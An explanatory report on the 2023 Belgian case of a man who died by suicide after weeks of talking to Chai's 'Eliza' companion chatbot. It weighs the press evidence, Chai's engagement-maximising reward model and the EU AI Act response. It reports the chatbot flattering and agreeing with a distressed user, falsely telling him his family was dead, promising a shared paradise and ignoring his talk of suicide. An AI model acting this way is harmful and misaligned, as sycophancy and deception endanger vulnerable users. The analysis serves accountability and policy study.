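# The 2023 Belgian chatbot suicide case: "Eliza", the Chai app and the policy response

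## What La Libre reported, and what the evidence shows

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with "Eliza", a chatbot on the app Chai. The journalist Pierre-François Lovens based the article, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023), on an interview with the man's widow and on the conversations themselves, and gave the couple the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire. Belgium's suicide-prevention lines are 1813 in Dutch, 0800 32 123 in French and 02 648 40 14 in English, with 112 for immediate danger, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium's centre for suicide prevention calls for volunteers* (2026).

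Chai offers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or entertainment more than for completing tasks. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) points out that many users find comfort in them and describe good experiences that never make the news. The chatbots run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever comes before. Vice's coverage of the case, *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who had warned about an earlier experiment with chatbots in counselling. She said that such programs have no empathy and no understanding of the situation, but that people assign meaning to their text because it sounds plausible.

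The tendency is called the ELIZA effect, after a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. ELIZA did little more than rephrase what users typed. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum describes being startled at how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Chai's default character was also called Eliza, but it ran on a far more capable program. Chai had built that program on GPT-J, a freely available language model from the research group EleutherAI, although La Libre's introduction said that Eliza used ChatGPT technology. The Brussels Times corrected its own story on this point a day after publication.

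### The two years before

Claire said all was well until about two years before she spoke to the newspaper. She and Pierre had been married for several years, had two young children and lived comfortably. Pierre worked as a researcher in the health sector, and his employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate. He lost enthusiasm when the results of his latest publication fell short of his expectations, and he set the thesis aside, at least for a time.

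He turned to climate change instead, and Claire said he was as thorough about it as he was about everything. He read the French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici and Pablo Servigne, who writes about the collapse of societies. He always kept a copy of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on the exhaustion of the planet's resources, within reach. Claire called it an obsession. He withdrew from his family into his reading. When he talked to her about the climate, he said he no longer saw any human solution and placed all his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. He also became very religious.

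La Libre is not quite consistent about where Pierre's faith in AI came from. It reports that he had this faith before his first conversation with Eliza, but says in its closing lines that the chatbot convinced him AI would save the planet. More likely, the conversations strengthened a belief he already held.

Pierre had also gone through a crisis about a year earlier, long before he came across the chatbot, and Claire had pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment. Claire remembered the psychiatrist telling Pierre that he was "an original", which in French is closer to "an eccentric".

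Pierre began talking to Eliza six weeks before his death. He told Claire that it was a chatbot from an American start-up, and at first she paid little attention. Then he typed on his phone or laptop more and more, morning and evening, until there seemed to be room for nothing else. Claire compared it to a drug. She didn't learn what he and the chatbot had written to each other until after his death, when she and her relatives found all the conversations on his computer and phone. She declined to give the date of his death, saying only that it was recent, so the "March 2023" that later accounts give for his death is the date of the article.

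### How the conversations changed

Pierre started by discussing overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what new technology might do about such crises. Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethics and law of AI at Vlerick Business School, also studied the exchanges. In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, an interview the newspaper ran alongside the main story, she told Lovens (2023) that she found the early ones fairly standard.

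La Libre read the logs and was struck that Eliza almost always followed Pierre's reasoning. The chatbot's replies flattered him, never contradicted him, and seemed to push him deeper into his fears. He had already cut himself off from the people who might have argued with him, so this constant agreement was bad for him, however harmless each reply may have looked on its own.

Then the replies became stranger. When Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, the chatbot answered that they were dead. When he asked whether he loved Claire more than Eliza, it replied, "I feel that you love me more than her". A little later, it promised to stay with him forever, saying, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise." (Both quotations are translated.) When Claire went back over the logs, she saw the relationship turn mystical at some point. Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing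 himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence.

He also told the chatbot outright that he was thinking of suicide. It did not try to dissuade him, according to *'We will live as one in heaven'*, the English summary by the national news agency, Belga. De Ketelaere told Lovens that the chat should have stopped or given a warning as soon as the word suicide came up, but that it went on as if nothing had happened. In the last exchange, which La Libre printed, the chatbot treats Pierre's wish to die like any other subject, asking questions and offering comfort, and does not argue against it or point him to a doctor or a helpline.

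### Where the story came from

La Libre interviewed Claire and her parents for at least two hours and reported that they answered every question. Claire said she wanted to shield her children from publicity and to keep others from going through what her husband had. La Libre had access to the conversations, but it published only a few lines and the final exchange from six weeks of daily talk.

De Ketelaere put the family in touch with the newspaper. She had appeared on *Terzake*, a current-affairs programme of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, to talk about ChatGPT and call for more accountability from technology companies. Claire's father heard her and wrote to her about his son-in-law. She met the family and sat in on the newspaper's interview. She was both the go-between and an expert source for the story, and she told Lovens that the European Commission should classify chatbots as "high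 risk" or "unacceptable". This doesn't make her account false, but the public learned of Pierre's death through someone who already had a view of what should be done in response.

One of De Ketelaere's conclusions goes beyond the evidence. She inferred from Eliza's exclamation marks and phrases such as "Oh, God no…" that a person had been amusing themselves at Pierre's expense through the chatbot. But a language model trained on human conversation will produce such exclamations unaided, and nobody has published any evidence that a person was writing to Pierre. De Ketelaere had herself found, in online discussions among people who made such characters, that the rules did not let them type replies in real time, though she said they could insert extracts from human dialogue to make a character sound more natural.

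### The objection from VRT

Tim Verheyden, who covers technology's influence on society for VRT, published a sceptical commentary the week after La Libre's report. He wrote that VRT and the magazine *Knack* had both known of the case for weeks, but that neither had been able to examine the death and its link to the chatbot objectively. Before a planned interview with the widow, VRT had put background questions to the family's intermediary, whom Verheyden described as a leading AI expert but did not name. VRT asked about the company behind the app, and whether Pierre had psychological problems before he found Eliza, might have had a psychosis, or was taking psychiatric medication, which can itself affect behaviour.

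VRT got no answers to its questions. The intermediary called them intrusive and sensational, and said the aim was to discuss thoroughly how to prevent such deaths, including how the law might give chatbots a higher risk rating. VRT decided not to take part in the interview. Verheyden added that by then VRT was no longer welcome at it.

Verheyden also argued that the newspaper had printed a very small part of six weeks of conversation, and that it was hard to prove a direct link with the suicide from that excerpt. In his view, the excerpt showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped the man. He wondered whether software should be expected to do that, though he granted that a chatbot could refer people to suicide-prevention services and that critics had long complained that this safeguard was missing. He objected that a slightly too simple story was being pushed very hard.

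Pierre's family has every right to keep his medical history private, but this means outsiders cannot weigh that history against the conversations. La Libre's report gives only part of it. The report mentions the emergency visit and, briefly, a psychiatrist whom Pierre consulted from time to time, but not when those consultations began, what they were for or whether he took any medication. The Flemish newspaper De Standaard, in a report that a reader translated into English under the title *chatbot convinces belgian to commit suicide*, stated that Pierre had a history of psychological difficulties but gave no detail.

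Some later papers have given an answer that VRT could not get. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists the case under "psychosis". *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites it as a possible example of bizarre delusion, but acknowledges that systematic clinical documentation of such cases is scarce. No diagnosis of Pierre is public. An emergency psychiatrist who saw him about a year earlier sent him home without treatment, which is weak evidence against psychosis at that time and little guide to his state during the last six weeks.

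The counterargument to Verheyden comes from people who knew Pierre. Claire acknowledged that he had been unwell and that she had worried about his mental state before he ever opened the app, but she is convinced he would be alive without those six weeks. La Libre reported that the psychiatrist he saw occasionally agreed and was very shocked by the news. This is the strongest support for her view because it comes from a clinician who had met Pierre, but it is a single sentence with no name, quotation or reasons. It does not make clear whether the psychiatrist had read the conversations or spoke to the newspaper directly.

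### Failure to intervene, encouragement, and cause

Most retellings of the case conflate three claims: that the chatbot failed to intervene, that it encouraged Pierre to die, and that he would have lived without it.

The claim that the chatbot failed to intervene is well supported. La Libre and De Ketelaere both read the logs and reported the failure, the printed excerpt supports this, and Verheyden conceded it. There is also evidence from outside the family's account. De Standaard tested the app, raising the subject of suicide in more than one conversation, and was never referred to a specialised service. William Beauchamp, a co-founder of the company, told Vice that his team had worked around the clock to add a help message once it heard about the death, which strongly suggests that the app had not shown Pierre one.

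Whether the chatbot encouraged Pierre depends on what "encouraged" means. It seems clear from La Libre's description of the logs that the chatbot's replies encouraged his beliefs and his despair. There is also a fair case that they made death look welcoming. The chatbot promised a shared life in paradise to a man who was thinking about sacrificing himself, which is more than failing to object, and Verheyden's reading of the excerpt is too generous to the software on this point. But La Libre gave no dates for the lines it quoted and little of the text around them, so a reader cannot tell whether the promise came before or after Pierre first spoke of dying, or what he had just written. No published line shows the chatbot encouraging him in the strongest sense, by urging him to end his life. La Libre itself wrote only that Eliza did nothing to prevent the death.

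Other outlets were less careful, and each claimed more than La Libre's article, the one source they all depend on. De Standaard wrote that the chatbot "seemed to encourage" the idea of sacrifice, and the reader who translated the article put "convinces" in the title. Pierre had asked the chatbot whom he loved more, and Belga presented its reply as an attempt to persuade him. Vice stated flatly that the chatbot had encouraged the user to kill himself, citing the widow's statements and the logs. In 2025 Krook wrote that a chatbot had encouraged a Belgian man to kill himself and meet it in heaven, citing only La Libre's article.

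La Libre's headline claim, that Pierre would have lived without Eliza, is the hardest to support. Claire saw him every day and noticed the change over those six weeks, so her judgement deserves weight. But it is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can establish from chat logs. Pierre had two years of deepening anxiety behind him, a stalled career, a crisis serious enough for an emergency visit, and a growing isolation that Claire herself gave as the reason he took to the chatbot. His distress may have driven the long hours with Eliza, and those hours may have made the distress worse. Both may be true, and the published material offers no way to separate them. It is reasonable to believe that the conversations contributed, but nobody outside the family and his doctors can say how much, or whether they were decisive, and perhaps the family and doctors cannot either.

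An official inquiry might have narrowed this down. Krook cites the British case of a teenager who had seen a lot of self-harm material through the recommender systems of Instagram and Pinterest. A coroner found that the technology had contributed to the death. There is no comparable finding about Pierre's death, and no public record of an inquest, a criminal complaint or a lawsuit. The family has made no known statement since the interview. Their only other reported step was a conversation with Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, the week before the article appeared, according to The Brussels Times.

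## How Chai built its chatbots and how the company responded

In March 2023 Chai Research, the company behind the app, was based in Palo Alto, California, and had only a handful of employees. William Beauchamp, who founded it with Thomas Rialan, told Vice that the app had 5 million users. He probably meant everyone who had ever signed up. CHAI, as the company now styles itself, reports 500,000 daily users for October 2023 in its published timeline.

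Users picked a character to talk to, a persona made by giving the language model a name, a description and an opening message. The choices included "your goth friend" and "possessive girlfriend", and users could add their own by writing the first message, listing facts for the character to remember and setting a prompt to steer new conversations. Chai did not market the app as mental-health care. Free users could send 70 messages a day, and De Standaard reported that the app constantly pressed them to subscribe for €14 a month. The app filtered sexual content, but users could turn the filter off in the settings.

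Vice found that, besides the default Eliza, users had made several characters with that name, each with a different personality. Nobody has established which one Pierre talked to, so another user may have written part of its personality.

### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Beauchamp, Rialan and twelve co-authors described the company's technique in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023), a paper that came out the same month as La Libre's story. They wanted chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention", where retention is the share of users who come back. They built their system in three steps.

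Chai first fine-tuned GPT-J by training it further on novels and other literature. The company had found that standard collections of conversation made the replies bland, and that fiction, with its dialogue, made them more captivating.

Then they trained a reward model, a second, smaller model that scores possible replies. Developers often pay people to rank replies for this purpose, but Chai used the behaviour of its own users. The company had gathered 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, and a record of what the user did next. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it, and as a failure otherwise. Some versions also counted a reply as a failure if the user requested a different one. The reward model learned to use the last stretch of a conversation to estimate how likely a new reply was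 to count as engaging. The largest training run used 24 million of the 50 million examples.

The third step took place while the user waited. The system drew N candidate replies from the fine-tuned model and sent the one with the highest score:

reply sent = argmax R(r), over all r in S

Here S is the set of candidates, R(r) is the reward model's score for the reply r, and "argmax" picks the candidate with the highest score. N was normally 4. Drawing 16 candidates made conversations even longer but took more computing power and risked slowing the replies.

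Suppose a user writes late at night that the news is keeping them awake. The candidates and scores below are invented.

| Candidate reply | Score R(r) |
|---|---|
| "Try to sleep. It may look different in the morning." | 0.38 |
| "Could you talk to your sister about it tomorrow?" | 0.45 |
| "The news is awful at the moment." | 0.52 |
| "It frightens me too. What scares you most?" | 0.81 |

The system sends the fourth reply. The first two might help the user more, but following their advice means ending the chat, and the reward model has learned to give lower scores to replies that come just before users leave.

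The score does not measure the user's welfare. If a reply persuaded a person in crisis to stop typing and ring a helpline, it would count as a failure in the training data, just as a boring reply would. A reply that fed someone's fears would count as a success as long as they kept writing. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they find a chatbot captivating. This is surely true of many users, but people also keep going out of worry or compulsion, and the researchers did not test for that.

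### What the live tests found

Their main measure was mean conversation length:

MCL(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ |C|, summed over all conversations C in D

D is a set of conversations, |D| is the number of conversations in it, and |C| is the number of exchanges in a conversation C. Three conversations of 4, 10 and 40 exchanges have a mean length of 54/3, or 18 exchanges.

Irvine and colleagues ran the tests on Chai's users as they used the app. They randomly assigned people to the same chatbot with or without the reward model, and usually tracked the conversations for twelve hours. To measure retention, they followed at least 10,000 new users in each group for thirty days. In the abstract, they report conversations up to 70% longer, but the individual results in the body of the paper are lower. The reward model alone lengthened conversations by about 51% in its best test, and by 54% in combination with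 a differently tuned version of GPT-J.

The best reward model raised retention at day 30 by a relative 30.3%, give or take 4.5 points. If 10 in every 100 users would have stayed without the reward model, about 13 would have with it. The authors did not publish the actual shares.

The reward model that raised retention most, by 30.3%, was trained both on whether the conversation continued and on whether users had rejected a reply. It made conversations 16.8% longer. Training only on whether the conversation continued lengthened conversations more, by 23.6%, but raised retention by just 12.1%. The better-performing system therefore took some account of what people disliked, but their dislike of particular replies is a poor measure of whether the app was good for them.

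The paper is plainly a draft, since one result appears as "X%" and the text still contains an author's note about a line to add. But the groups were large, and there is little reason to doubt that the method kept people talking.

The headline figures also leave out the heaviest users. On 25 October 2022 the platform recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (about 6,400) had more than 500, and 0.1% (about 530) had more than 5,000. Because a few enormous conversations can distort an average, the authors reasonably counted only those of up to 100 messages. But Pierre wrote to Eliza morning and evening for weeks, so his conversations may well have exceeded that limit.

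It is also unclear whether the reward model chose any of the replies that Pierre read. According to the company's timeline, it deployed its first in-house model in February 2023 and the system that picks the best of four replies in March, though some users had the reward model earlier as part of the tests. Without a date for Pierre's death, it is impossible to tell from the timeline which version he used, and the paper does not show this either. The reward model may have selected the promise of a shared life in paradise from four candidates, or the promise may have been the first reply generated by a model trained on novels.

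### Was there a person behind Eliza?

The model's training on fiction is further evidence against De Ketelaere's belief that someone had been toying with Pierre through the chatbot. Characters in novels swear and complain about their jobs, so a model trained on novels would be expected to produce lines such as "Work sucks", which she cited to Lovens.

She also pointed out that Eliza claimed to remember earlier discussions, which she called a lie because a chatbot does not remember. But a language model receives the recent part of a conversation as input each time it produces a reply, so it can refer back to that part without human help. It may well also generate claims to remember things it has no access to, again without a person stepping in.

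De Ketelaere had better evidence about the people who made the characters. She had found that they could give a chatbot traits such as jealous, controlling or loving, and that one of them went by the name "Pervert Bully". If a user created Pierre's Eliza, that person may have set its manner in advance without ever seeing his messages. That would be human influence, though much weaker than she suspected. Chai had also been openly available in Apple's App Store since November 2022, although she spoke of the "dark web".

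Her general worry that chatbots manipulate their users applies even when no prankster is involved. The company designed its system to influence users by picking each reply to keep them typing.

### What the founders said and did

De Standaard contacted Chai at the end of the week before La Libre's story appeared. Its journalists had posed as a depressed user, received replies that encouraged suicide, and sent Rialan a screenshot. He replied that the chatbots were meant as friends, that the company had never intended to hurt anyone, and that a very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning that directed users to an aid organisation.

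Beauchamp described this help message to Vice as a text underneath the conversation, like those on Twitter and Instagram. When Vice tested the app, it still obtained very harmful material about suicide by explicitly asking for it. Such a notice is useful, but it doesn't change the chatbot's reply. Both newsrooms were trying to provoke the chatbot, so although their results are good evidence that the safeguards were weak, they are a poor guide to what Pierre read.

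Rialan told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, GPT-J, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. His account fits the paper, in which Irvine and colleagues wrote about engagement and entertainment, but he added that the company had also tuned for emotion.

After the death, Chai kept training its system for longer chat sessions. In May 2023 the company began to use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself to earn higher scores. The earlier system had only chosen among the chatbot's replies. According to the company's timeline, the purpose was to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". In June it deployed a larger reward model, again with longer sessions as a goal.

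### The safety paper of June 2023

That same month the company published an account of its safeguards, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), with Beauchamp as a co-author. The paper does not mention the Belgian case or explain what the app should do when a user talks about suicide.

Their most substantial safeguard was a test for new characters. The system fed each one thousands of past conversations, and an automatic classifier checked its replies. If the classifier flagged the replies as unsafe, Chai kept the character off the platform. This could catch a character that responds badly to a desperate message, if the classifier is accurate. The paper does not report how many characters failed or how often the classifier was wrong.

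To show that the platform had become safer, Lu and colleagues listed words related to hate, self-harm, sex and violence, and calculated what share of all the words in each day's conversations was on the list. The share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy.

This is a poor measure of the danger in Pierre's case. Such a list would probably not catch any word in "We will live together, as one person, in paradise". A reply that mentioned suicide to urge someone to get help could also make the day's score worse.

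Lu and colleagues also wrote that Chai logged every conversation and stored it on a private server. If the company was already doing this in early 2023, it should have been able to find out which Eliza chatbot Pierre used and which model produced the replies, but it has not disclosed either.

### Growth, regulators and outside tests

Chai has grown since. CHAI (2025) reported more than 10 million users, 11 engineers and revenue running at $40 million a year. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) puts downloads from Google's app store alone at 10 million. By July 2026 the company reported yearly revenue of over $100 million and a team of about 15. It still trains its models to increase time spent on the app. In its timeline, it reports that larger models raised both "screentime" and revenue by 25% in December 2025.

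The most detailed outside look at Chai's safeguards comes from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to Chai and three other companion services, asking how they protected children. A company that failed to answer risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026) reports the answers, which cover July to September 2025.

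The regulator, eSafety, found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. The founders had announced a feature to do this two and a half years earlier. In the same document, however, Chai said that when it flagged a message about self-harm, another model took over and provided "resources and de-escalation". eSafety ran no technical tests, so it is hard to know what a user in distress would have seen.

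Chai also reported the equivalent of 6.5 people working on trust and safety, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. It said it chose not to use sentiment analysis, which looks for signs of negative emotion in what users write, because this was "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". Instead, it tried to identify users' intent. Many people do use the app to write stories, but a safeguard has to distinguish them from someone like Pierre, who began by discussing his real fears about the climate.

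Chai told eSafety that it now used a reward model to stop harmful replies on all the models it hosted itself. A scoring system like the one in its 2023 design can therefore be used for more than increasing engagement. An outside partner hosted another model and checked users' messages but not the model's replies. Chai also stopped offering free access in Australia from 8 March 2026.

In December 2025 a group of US state attorneys general warned 13 companies, including Chai, about delusional replies and "sycophantic" chatbots, which single-mindedly seek the user's approval. The Connecticut Attorney General put the number of signatories at 42. Chai had earlier received an open letter about harm to children from 44 attorneys general, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*.

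These letters are warnings, and court cases so far give little guidance on how a lawsuit over Pierre's death might end. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed the American cases up to 25 October 2026 and found that no court had yet held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

An independent test from Harvard Business School was more favourable to Chai. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps responded when a user said goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app and looked for replies that used guilt, pressure or curiosity to keep the user from leaving, such as "You're leaving already?"

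| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Chai's figure is 27 replies out of 200, the second lowest of the six apps. The lowest is Flourish, a wellness app the researchers included as a contrast. Their widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish; with all six apps, it would be 31%.

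This is a surprisingly good result for a company that had trained its chatbots to make sessions less likely to end, and a reason not to assume that such training always produces clinging replies. But the test has limits. The researchers reached Chai through its programming interface, while for three of the other apps they picked popular characters from the screen. Four exchanges with a simulated user also reveal little about what a chatbot might write after six weeks with a lonely and frightened person.

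Chai's latest public safety claims are in PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a July press release in interview form. The app was then going through Apple's App Store review. Beauchamp called the new version the safest yet and described an "entirely new AI governance system", which the team had finished after working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on a Saturday. The release contains no test results.

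## The Belgian reaction and the AI Act

Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation, who had spoken with Pierre's family, called the death "a grave precedent", in Belga's translation. In a press release quoted in La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023), he wrote that it was essential to identify who was responsible for such an event, and that technology could not let "content publishers" escape responsibility. On an app like Chai, the publisher could be the company or the user who wrote a character, and it is unclear from the quoted words which Michel meant.

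Michel also announced a working group to study the draft AI Act and propose "essential adaptations". The Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament was still working on its own. Michel wanted the final text to assign some AI applications a higher level of risk.

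### The open letter of 30 March 2023

Two days after its report, La Libre printed an open letter by five academics: Nathalie Smuha and Pierre Dewitte of KU Leuven, Mieke De Ketelaere, Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna and Yves Poullet of the University of Namur. Fifty others co-signed it, including lawyers, engineers, doctors and philosophers.

They argued that the draft AI Act would do little about a chatbot like Eliza. Its strict rules applied to "high-risk" systems, a category that did not include chatbots as such. Chatbot providers only had to tell people that they were dealing with a bot. The draft did ban manipulation, but only where it led to physical or mental harm, which they thought would be hard to prove. They expected the law to take effect in 2025 at the earliest and called it too little, too late. In the meantime, they asked for an awareness campaign and research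 on how AI affects fundamental rights, and for developers to deal with risks before releasing a product.

In its introduction to the letter, the newspaper referred to a suicide after a chatbot's "incitations" (incitement), which is stronger than anything in its own report. The legal argument doesn't depend on that word, because the draft had the same gaps whether Eliza had urged Pierre to die or had merely failed to object.

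De Ketelaere had gone further, telling Lovens that chatbots should be classed as "unacceptable" or "high risk". The law bans unacceptable practices but allows a high-risk system to be sold if its provider manages the risks, documents the system and allows for human oversight. A ban on all chatbots would have included customer-service bots, so high-risk status for companion chatbots was the more realistic demand.

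### Two complaints under existing law

Three of the letter's authors did not wait for the new Act. De Ketelaere, Dewitte and Smuha joined the privacy specialist Thomas Ghys in SAICC, a collective that, according to its *About us*, aims to use existing law to hold the makers of AI companions to account. It filed two complaints against Chai in Belgium.

SAICC's *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (2023) went to the data protection authority on 15 April. It argued that the Belgian authority could act alone, without the EU procedure for sharing cases between national regulators. The second complaint, SAICC's *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), went to the economy ministry on 3 June and relied on the general duty in Belgian law to sell only safe products. Chai's terms of service gave EU users the protection of their home country's law, so the company's base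 in California was no obstacle. The complainants doubted that Chai had assessed the risks before launch. They also objected that the app stores presented the chatbots as friends without an adequate warning about what they might write.

In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte explained that Chai was chosen over its competitors because the company left part of the work of keeping chatbots safe to the users who built them, and rewarded those users for engagement. He also cited a Reddit post in which William Beauchamp acknowledged that the company had not thought about privacy.

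The product-safety complaint probably suited Pierre's case better, because it concerned whether the app was safe for foreseeable users and did not require proof that anyone had meant to manipulate them. But the published evidence only partly supports its unqualified claim that the chatbot had contributed to a suicide by encouraging suicidal thoughts and actions. Neither authority is known to have published a decision.

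### Michel's answer in parliament

Michel returned to the case in the Chamber's justice committee on 7 June 2023. The Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Compte rendu intégral* (2023), the verbatim record, shows that three members had submitted questions about AI, but only Erik Gilissen of the far-right party Vlaams Belang was there to ask his, which concerned ChatGPT and privacy. Michel raised Pierre's death himself and said that the story had touched him deeply. Gilissen did not address it in his reply, and the French summary printed beside the Dutch speech leaves it out.

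Michel said he could perfectly understand why experts wanted a six-month moratorium on the riskiest forms of AI, but he did not propose one. He immediately added that Europe was concentrating on regulation. Neither Belgium nor the EU imposed a moratorium.

His main proposal was to reopen the debate on risk levels. He argued that the Council had settled its position before ChatGPT existed, although ChatGPT had been released six days before the Council did so. He said Belgium was already pressing for a new discussion in the coming negotiations with Parliament and would make it a priority when it held the Council presidency in early 2024.

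Belgium took over the Council presidency on 1 January 2024, too late to shape the political deal on the Act, which negotiators had reached in December 2023 under the Spanish presidency. Its job was to finish the text and get it adopted, and Michel chaired the meeting of ministers that gave final approval on 21 May. Belgium could have argued for a higher risk class during the 2023 talks, but those took place largely behind closed doors. Michel's working group is not known to have published any proposals. Companion chatbots did not become a high-risk category.

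The week before the hearing, Michel had also asked his European colleagues for an agency for algorithms, which would check that the applications people use work properly and keep users fully informed. The EU never created one. The closest thing is the AI Office, which the Commission set up within its own services in 2024, but it mainly supervises general-purpose models rather than vetting consumer apps.

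Michel told the committee that an awareness campaign about the dangers of AI, which the open letter had asked for, would start soon. It is unclear what the campaign consisted of or whom it reached.

The EU has only partly acted on his point about responsibility. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, still wants rules on "conversational liability" for chatbots but acknowledges that the EU is moving towards deregulation (Lagodinsky, in *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*). The EU did revise its general product liability directive, which now treats software as a product and covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so they cannot help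 Pierre's family.

### From the 2021 draft to the final text

Two of the practices prohibited by Article 5 of the Act could matter here: manipulation (Article 5(1)(a)) and the exploitation of vulnerable people (Article 5(1)(b)). Both provisions changed a good deal between the Commission's draft and the final law.

| | Commission draft, April 2021 | Final Act, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques under (a) | Subliminal only | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
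| Link to behaviour | Used in order to distort it materially | Material distortion is the objective or the effect |
| Decisions under (a) | No separate test | The technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to decide in an informed way, and causes a decision they would not otherwise have taken |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm |
| Vulnerability under (b) | Age, or physical or mental disability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |

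In both versions it is enough that the harm is likely, though the final Act says "reasonably likely".

The Belgian case cannot explain all of these changes. The Council's text of December 2022 already covered distortion as an effect and included a person's social or economic situation. The broader range of techniques and the "significant harm" threshold came from the position Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, eleven weeks after La Libre's report, so the case could in principle have influenced those.

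But critics had already asked for the broader wording. On 21 March 2023, a week before Pierre's death became public, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2023) objected in *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* that the draft covered only subliminal techniques. They pointed out that evidence for the power of subliminal messages was weak, and that others had already called for a wider ban. Their main example was the British teenager's death that Krook also cites.

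The Act's 180 recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, do not mention the Belgian case, and no known published document from the negotiations attributes a change to it. The case may have made some lawmakers more receptive to an argument that was already circulating, but there is no evidence that it did more.

The final text also did not address most of the open letter's complaints. Chatbots as such are still not classed as high-risk, and the main requirement for them is still disclosure. The harm must now be "significant", which does not make it easier to prove.

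### Would the ban catch a chatbot like Eliza?

The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, so they did not apply when Pierre used the app. If a companion chatbot on sale in Belgium today treated a distressed man the way La Libre reported that Eliza treated Pierre, the Act would apply wherever the provider was based, because it covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market.

A regulator would first have to examine the chatbot's technique. The man read every word, so nothing about it was subliminal, and the case would depend on whether the chatbot used "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Falsely telling someone that his wife and children are dead is deceptive in the ordinary sense, but it would be harder to show that the deception was purposeful. Chai set out to keep people talking, and there is no evidence that it set out to deceive them. In its February 2025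 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, the Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its makers intending it. On that reading, a model that learned to hold users' attention by feeding their fears could fall under the ban. A company could reply that constant agreement is a design flaw rather than a technique, or that the character was playing a role in a story.

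The regulator would also need to show that the chatbot distorted the man's behaviour by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision, and so led him to make one he would not otherwise have made. This is the legal version of the claim in La Libre's headline, and it is just as hard to prove. It might be easier to prove for smaller decisions, such as staying online through the night or not calling a doctor. Chai's randomised tests are strong evidence that the design changed what users did, but coming back to an app is not in itself a sign of impaired judgement.

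The seriousness of the harm is the easiest part of the ban to establish. A death by suicide is plainly significant harm, the provider need not have intended it, and the Act's recitals include harm that accumulates over time. The Commission's guidelines give a chatbot that encourages self-harm as an example. Because the ban also covers harm that is "reasonably likely", a regulator could rely on repeated tests of the app, like those by De Standaard and Vice, without having to prove what caused one particular death.

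Point (b) does not require a manipulative technique, but the system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A teenager would qualify by age. Pierre was in his thirties, employed and comfortably off. He might have qualified if he had a long-term mental impairment that amounted to a disability, but no diagnosis is public. His isolation would probably not have counted, because the guidelines exclude loneliness from point (b) on the ground that anyone can experience it. According to the guidelines, exploiting loneliness may still fall under point (a).

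A regulator would have an arguable case under point (a) and a weak one under point (b). *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* (2025) criticises the Act's treatment of manipulation for imprecise definitions, and the word "purposefully" is a fair example. A company aware of the Act could avoid putting such a purpose in writing.

### The high-risk list and the duty to disclose

Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Companionship is not among them. The biometrics section includes emotion recognition, but only from biometric data such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words. The Commission can add uses on its own only within these eight areas, so adding a new area for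 companion chatbots would require legislation.

A chatbot can also count as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside certification. An app sold as therapy might therefore face strict rules that would not apply to Chai, which was not marketed that way.

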